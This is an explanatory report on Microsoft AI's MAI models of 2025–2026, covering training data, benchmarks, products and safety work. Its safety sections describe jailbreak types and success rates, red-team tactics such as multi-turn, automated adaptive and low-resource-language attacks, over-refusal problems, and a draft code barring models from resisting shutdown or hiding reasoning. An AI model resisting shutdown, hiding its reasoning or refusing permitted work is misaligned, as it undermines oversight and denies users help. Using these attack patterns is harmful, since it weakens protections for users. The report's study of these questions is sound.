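Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "clean, enterprise-grade data, without distillation from third-party models". Distillation is quicker, but the team argues that distilled models are harder to steer and to keep improving. The team kept synthetic text out of pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from the web data. Some almost certainly got through, since the web pages run to September 2025 and no filter catches everything. The team also excluded ready-made training datasets and Hugging Face, a site where developers share them.

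Not all of the "clean" data was licensed, however. According to gentic.news, which cited the software developer Simon Willison, the data included Microsoft's own crawl of 1.2 trillion web pages, which filtering reduced to 794 billion. The team also drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Microsoft licensed some material, and its crawler obeys the standard file in which a website can refuse collection, but much of the rest is public text whose owners hadn't refused.

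Microsoft AI kept private customer data out of pre-training unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it. For reinforcement learning, however, it used consumer Copilot conversations from people who had not opted out, after filtering out personal information.

Language models also helped with much of the data work. They judged the quality of documents and picked out the useful text from cluttered pages, though they could only keep or delete words. A small model from Alibaba found documents with similar meanings. For reinforcement learning, language models rewrote exam problems, set up the software projects, graded answers and generated 130,000 tool-use tasks, such as booking travel. So the ban on synthetic text applied only through mid-training.

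The narrower claim, that Microsoft did not copy its model's abilities from another company's model, still looks sound. MAI-Thinking-1 learned from the answers of other models, but those were Microsoft's own specialist models, trained from the same base. If some of the graders came from other companies, MAI-Thinking-1 would have learned a little of their judgement, but much less than it would have learned by imitating their answers.

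### Test results

MAI-Thinking-1 is very strong at competition mathematics, decent at fixing software and clearly behind on several other tests. These are some of the scores that Microsoft AI published, with the other models' scores taken from their own developers:

| Test | What it measures | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
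| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | — | — |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | — | 80.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software tasks | 52.8 | — | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in a command line | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on the AIME is less than half a question out of 30. The 94.5% on the 2026 AIME is more useful because that exam took place after Microsoft had collected its web pages. The model may have done poorly on Terminal-Bench because Microsoft didn't train it on tasks of that kind. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat MAI-Thinking-1 on every test in the table for which both have scores.

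Microsoft also paid evaluators from Surge AI to compare answers to 1,276 everyday requests, all in English. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%, with the rest tied. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% and lost 52%. Its narrow win over Sonnet came from shorter answers and a better tone, as the two were about equal on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Some of the requests came from Copilot logs, and Microsoft had used Copilot logs to train the model's style, so the test may have favoured it slightly.

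### The other models of mid-2026

Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1 and six other models on the same day. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) presented them as products of a repeatable process for improving models and said that Microsoft was building a "superintelligence lab". Microsoft marketed MAI-Thinking-1 as a practical tool for businesses. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, it can take in a 600-page document and works with the Chat Completions interface, an OpenAI format that many developers already use. Customers could therefore try it without rewriting much of their software. They could also adapt MAI models to their own work through a service called Frontier Tuning (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026).

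In July, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model for finding security flaws. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* reports that MDASH, a larger system that includes the model, took first place on the CyberGym benchmark, 12 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos and at half the cost. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was meant to handle up to 90% of the tasks, while the system sent the hardest 10% to OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The score is therefore stronger evidence for the combined system than for the MAI model alone.

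Microsoft released MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash the same summer. It put the voice model into Azure Voice Live, its service for building voice agents. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* gives the goal as "Microsoft products, powered by Microsoft models". By October, the line also included MAI-Transcribe-2, a speech-to-text model, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a small coding model inside GitHub Copilot.

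### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI (2026) announced a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If the GPUs again ran at 20% of their rated speed, pre-training used about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, nearly four times the compute used for MAI-Base-1.

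Suleyman told staff the same day that the model was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. Business Insider reported the remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) relays its report in Chinese. Microsoft had privately compared the models using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models, and had measured how well each model predicted patterns in data. Few other companies could make this comparison, and outsiders can't repeat it. Ehsan (2026) observed in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that investors hardly reacted.

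On 22 November, OpenAI proposed that laboratories report their models' log-perplexity on a shared test. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower scores are better. Suleyman answered with a score of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2, a more modest figure than his previous one. According to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), this put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8.

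"In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim than "better", but the tests were different, and this one used OpenAI's text, which may favour OpenAI's models. Most likely, MAI-Base-2 is about as good as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement on MAI-1-preview, which placed 13th a year earlier, but OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.

Suleyman also said that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the compute of a DeepSeek model, presumably to reach the same quality. That saving is less remarkable given that Magic, a much smaller laboratory, had claimed in September to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026).

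### The November models

Microsoft released seven more models at its Ignite conference on 17 November, and this time it led with the price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares three of them with models from OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Opus and Haiku):

| Microsoft model | Compared with | Claimed quality | Claimed price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
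| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Better, on the CyberGymE2E test | Under 2% per task |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |

The savings would be large even if the claims were somewhat overstated. But "96% of the quality" can still mean noticeably more failures. If Opus 5.5 failed 20 tasks in 100, a model with 96% of its score would fail about 23, and someone would have to find and fix the extra three. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, describes a "cliff" in MAI Code 2's results on another coding test, SWE-Atlas, and argues that the 5% figure is incomplete. Good results on one coding test may not carry over to another, so it makes sense for a business to test the model on its own code before switching.

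### A frontier laboratory or a cheaper Copilot?

Microsoft describes the programme as an attempt to reach the frontier of AI, and the way it trains its models supports this. Microsoft AI built its own training software and had its first reasoning model learn to reason from scratch. It then trained a base model, which it compares with OpenAI's, for 38 days on 16,000 GPUs. If Microsoft had only wanted cheaper models for Copilot, it would have been quicker to train small ones on a stronger model's answers, as the Phi team had shown.

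The models Microsoft sells suggest the more modest aim, which is to do routine work with its own models and pay for the best ones only when necessary. Most of its models are small or specialised, and Microsoft said in its November announcement that customers need models cheap enough to run agents all day. In July, it still sent its hardest security problems to GPT 5.4.

The two aims are compatible, and cheap models for Copilot may help to justify the cost of the larger ones. So far, the savings are in products that customers can buy, but the case for Microsoft as a frontier laboratory depends mostly on a base model that few outsiders have used. In mid-November, a month after announcing MAI-Base-2, Microsoft still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning. A successor built on MAI-Base-2 would be a much better test of whether Microsoft can be a frontier laboratory.

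## Safety aims, tests and rules for the MAI models, 2025 to 2026

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman launched the Superintelligence Team with the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), in which he explained how he wants Microsoft to build very powerful AI. By superintelligence he means AI that far exceeds human performance and probably keeps improving itself. The "humanist" kind would stay under human control.

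This requires containment, which means securing and controlling a system, and alignment, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. Every developer would have to do both, and do so continually because the system would keep changing. Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" on how to guarantee safety.

He proposes avoiding the hardest version of the problem by having Microsoft AI build systems for particular fields, with "real restrictions on autonomy", rather than one unlimited system with "high degrees of autonomy". He expects these specialized systems to be easier to control. His examples are a personal companion, clean energy research and medicine. In medicine he points to MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best.

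Suleyman doesn't specify the restrictions, such as which actions would need a person's approval or what test result would make Microsoft stop. He asks who should judge whether people are at risk of losing control, but doesn't answer. He also concedes that less safe approaches might advance faster, which would put any company that accepted real limits at a disadvantage.

Microsoft AI's main language models aren't specialised. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a general-purpose model, and MAI-Base-2 is a larger general model. Microsoft could build a medical product on either, but the underlying model would still have all its other abilities. The argument that narrow systems are safer therefore applies only if Microsoft trains narrow models or reliably blocks a general model's other abilities.

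Microsoft now has a policy on emotional and social conversations with AI. It requires teams to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, objects instead to the essay's blanket statement that "humans matter more than AI". Its author worries that Suleyman will use the statement to dismiss every ethical concern about how people treat digital minds, but considers the essay an honest attempt to grapple with the future, though others might call it "safety washing". The statement only ranks people above AI, so AI systems could still matter somewhat, but Suleyman's essay never considers whether they might.

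### How safety entered the training

Microsoft AI taught MAI-Thinking-1 most of its safety behaviour through the specialist model for helpfulness and safety. The team sorted sensitive requests into harmful and borderline ones. MAI-Thinking-1 should refuse harmful requests outright, or partly refuse them and offer a safe alternative. It should answer borderline requests, which touch on a sensitive subject but have an acceptable answer.

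Other models scored each answer on whether it broke policy, whether it helped or refused as much as it should have, and whether its tone was right. A separate reward model scored its general quality. A weighted average of these scores would let good writing make up for harmful content. In an audit, Microsoft AI found that 87.8% of the answers that broke policy still got a score of 3 or more from the reward model.

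The team therefore added a gate that gives any answer that breaks policy the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. Only the remaining answers get the weighted average. If safety, quality and tone count equally, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a polished but harmful answer that scores 0, 1 and 1 averages 0.67, while a clumsy refusal that scores 1, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.6. Training would favour the harmful answer without the gate, which cuts that answer's reward to 0 and leaves the refusal's at 0.6. The gate doesn't help if every answer to a request breaks policy, because the rewards are then all equal.

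On its own, the gate would encourage needless refusals, a problem that Phi-3 already had. So Microsoft AI also gave each request a target (refuse, partly refuse or help) and penalised answers that refused when they should have helped. The training still favours caution, because a needless refusal only lowers the score, while a breach of policy cancels it.

The rewards for honesty had to strike a similar balance. A confident correct answer earned the most, and a hesitant correct one earned less, so that the model wouldn't hedge everything. Declining to answer was neutral, and a confident wrong answer lost the most. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 31 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29.

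When Microsoft AI combined its three specialist models, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the training examples but only 2% of the tokens, because answers about science and code are much longer. The team reports that this imbalance did no harm in practice.

### Jailbreak and refusal tests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Microsoft AI collected about 2,500 harmful scenarios from vendors, its own testers and public benchmarks, then turned them into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts of three types. The table shows how often each type succeeded, so lower is better:

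| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One simple change to a request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt or run over several messages | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as the other three models, though it had the worst score for combined changes. The other models' results also reflect safety filters that their providers run alongside them, which may make the models themselves look more resistant than they are. But Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 against the same families of attack it used in the test, which probably improved its results. The adaptive attacks worked at least a quarter of the time on all four models, so none is safe from a determined user without further protection.

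A second internal test checked whether the model refused harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. In five of eight subject areas, MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on safety, helpfulness or both. This count would include an area where the model was safer but refused more harmless requests. It gained most on elections, self-harm, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects. On AIR-Bench, a public safety benchmark, both models scored 88.

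According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company removed violent and sexually exploitative material from the training data, then tested MAI-Image-1 without filters and found that it could still produce some harmful images. Filters on prompts and finished images stopped most of these. The company then tightened the filter for images of children, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures. For MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images and rated the risk as low.

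### Red teaming

Red teaming, in which people try to make a model break its rules, can find failures that fixed tests miss. Microsoft AI's own red team held 15 rounds during MAI-Thinking-1's development and tried more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy areas. Each scenario was a conversation of 5 to 10 turns, so testers could keep trying after the model first refused. Different testers kept finding the same few weaknesses in successive versions of the model, so the team trained it against those weaknesses in general, not just against the prompts that had worked.

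The success rate of attacks in the areas Microsoft AI had prioritized fell by roughly 22% between the versions before the fixes and the final candidate. It fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. The overall figure is close to the lowest of these, so either mental health made up much of the testing or areas without published figures improved less. Microsoft AI published only the reductions, not the rates themselves, so outsiders can't tell how often the attacks still worked.

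Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately. They found it was vulnerable to automated attacks that adapt to its answers, and that it gave some harmful answers in less widely used languages that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI added training data to address both problems. It reports a large improvement against the automated attacks but says the gap between languages has only partly closed.

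Microsoft AI says its own red team worked mainly in English and did not test agentic tool use, in which a model takes actions through software. It also says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure how much a model could help someone with a task such as building a weapon, were "out of scope for this release".

Leaving out tool use is the more immediate problem. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* recommends the model for editing files, running tests and recovering from mistakes, and Microsoft listed agentic risks among the most important in its risk review. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do damage when it can change files. Microsoft first released the model only to selected customers in June and opened a public preview in August, so it had time for further testing in between.

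### The 2023 pledge

Three years earlier, in July 2023, Microsoft had joined six other companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In its own, more detailed version, Microsoft (2023) promised that, before release, outside experts would red-team any "new and highly capable" models it might train itself. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft would share summaries with "key stakeholders". It also promised to write a safety plan before it began training such a model.

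It isn't clear that MAI-Thinking-1 fell under this promise. The White House document applies its model-specific commitments only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, read this as excluding any model no more capable than GPT-4. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), likewise concluded that the commitments covered only the next generation of models.

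If "current" means July 2023, the promise applied to MAI-Thinking-1, which was well past the frontier of that date. If it means the time of a model's release, the promise did not apply, since Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". But the second reading would exempt every company except the leader, which is hard to reconcile with a safety commitment that seven companies signed. MAI-Thinking-1 also easily fits Microsoft's phrase "highly capable".

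On the broader reading, Microsoft kept only part of the promise. Outside vendors tested the model, including for misuse in cyberattacks, but Microsoft AI left out the structured tests of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft could also argue that the promise had expired, because the companies meant the commitments to last only until regulation covered much the same issues. By 2026, laws in the EU and California covered at least some of them.

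### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's current rules for dangerous capabilities are in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it first published in February 2025 and revised a year later. They grew out of commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the three capabilities that Microsoft already tracked:

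| Capability | High risk | Critical risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Substantially helps an expert with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Substantially helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Substantially helps a low- to medium-skilled attacker carry out highly destructive attacks | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert defeat well-protected targets |
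| Autonomy | Does several days' general work alone, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
| Loss of control | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Assessment has two stages. Microsoft first runs difficult general tests of abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during and after pre-training, after post-training and before release, then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier-level ability, specialists then examine the tracked capabilities directly, including by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools to see how much it can do. Microsoft must reduce a high or critical risk to medium or low before release, or pause development and deployment.

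Screening on general ability saves effort, but it could miss a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually good at one dangerous task. Microsoft says it wants to move towards testing for dangerous capabilities directly as those tests improve.

The first stage applies to any model covered by the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

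Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, but there is none for MAI-Thinking-1 in its model card or the safety sections of its technical report. This may be consistent with the framework, because a model below the legal thresholds needs no assessment and a model less capable than the leading ones may not reach the second stage. A published classification would be most useful for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, since a model that helps defenders find security flaws could also help attackers find them.

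### Legal duties and outside testers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. Developers of such models must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's frontier law requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs to publish a safety framework and report on each new model.

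Training MAI-Base-1 took about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, so MAI-Thinking-1 passed the EU threshold only if reinforcement learning added roughly 3 × 10^24 more. MAI-Base-2, at an estimated 2.6 × 10^25, is well above the EU threshold but at about a quarter of California's. If that estimate is right, Microsoft's own framework requires the company to assess MAI-Base-2, and the EU's stricter duties would apply to a product built on the model and sold in the EU.

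Other rules also cover less powerful models. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, and Microsoft published summaries for MAI-Image-1 and Phi-4-reasoning before the law took effect. For MAI-Image-1, Microsoft also published the model card and data summary that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, and says it was among the first companies to do so.

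The card for MAI-Thinking-1 contains much less information. Microsoft is the provider, but the entries for "public data summary", "supported language" and "acceptable use policy" read "the provider has not supplied this information". The safety section contains only a sentence about humanist superintelligence and a reference to the technical report. The card describes the private preview, so Microsoft may have filled these gaps for the public preview.

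Microsoft also has agreements with two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The agreements let evaluators with national security expertise examine how Microsoft's models behave when people try to misuse them. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The account of this work in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* doesn't link the partners to particular models, so it doesn't show whether any of them tested MAI-Thinking-1 for the capabilities that Microsoft AI left out.

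### The draft Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) and asked the public to comment. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Suleyman told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

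Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. These rules are more concrete than anything in Suleyman's essay. The second rule also supports the first, because people are more likely to notice a model trying to avoid shutdown if they can read its reasoning.

Checking whether models follow these rules will be hard. In its February framework, Microsoft said it was still researching how to test for loss of control before release, and it had not decided how much of this risk to accept. Until it has such a test, Microsoft can train its models to follow the ban on resisting shutdown, but it can't reliably verify that they do.

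The code also has to settle whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Microsoft AI had already trained MAI-Thinking-1 to rank instructions from the platform's owner, the developer building on it and the user, using examples where the three disagreed. The title of a commentary for businesses by Hennis (2026), *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, suggests that customers would not have the final say under the new code either.

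Hennis also points out that the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. This is a significant limit, because Microsoft still uses OpenAI's models for some of its hardest tasks. A customer could get answers from both covered and uncovered models within one Microsoft product.

Microsoft released the draft while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. Coordination would help with the problem he raised in his 2025 essay, that a careful company may lose ground to a less careful one. Microsoft could begin by publishing the risk classifications it promised in its framework.
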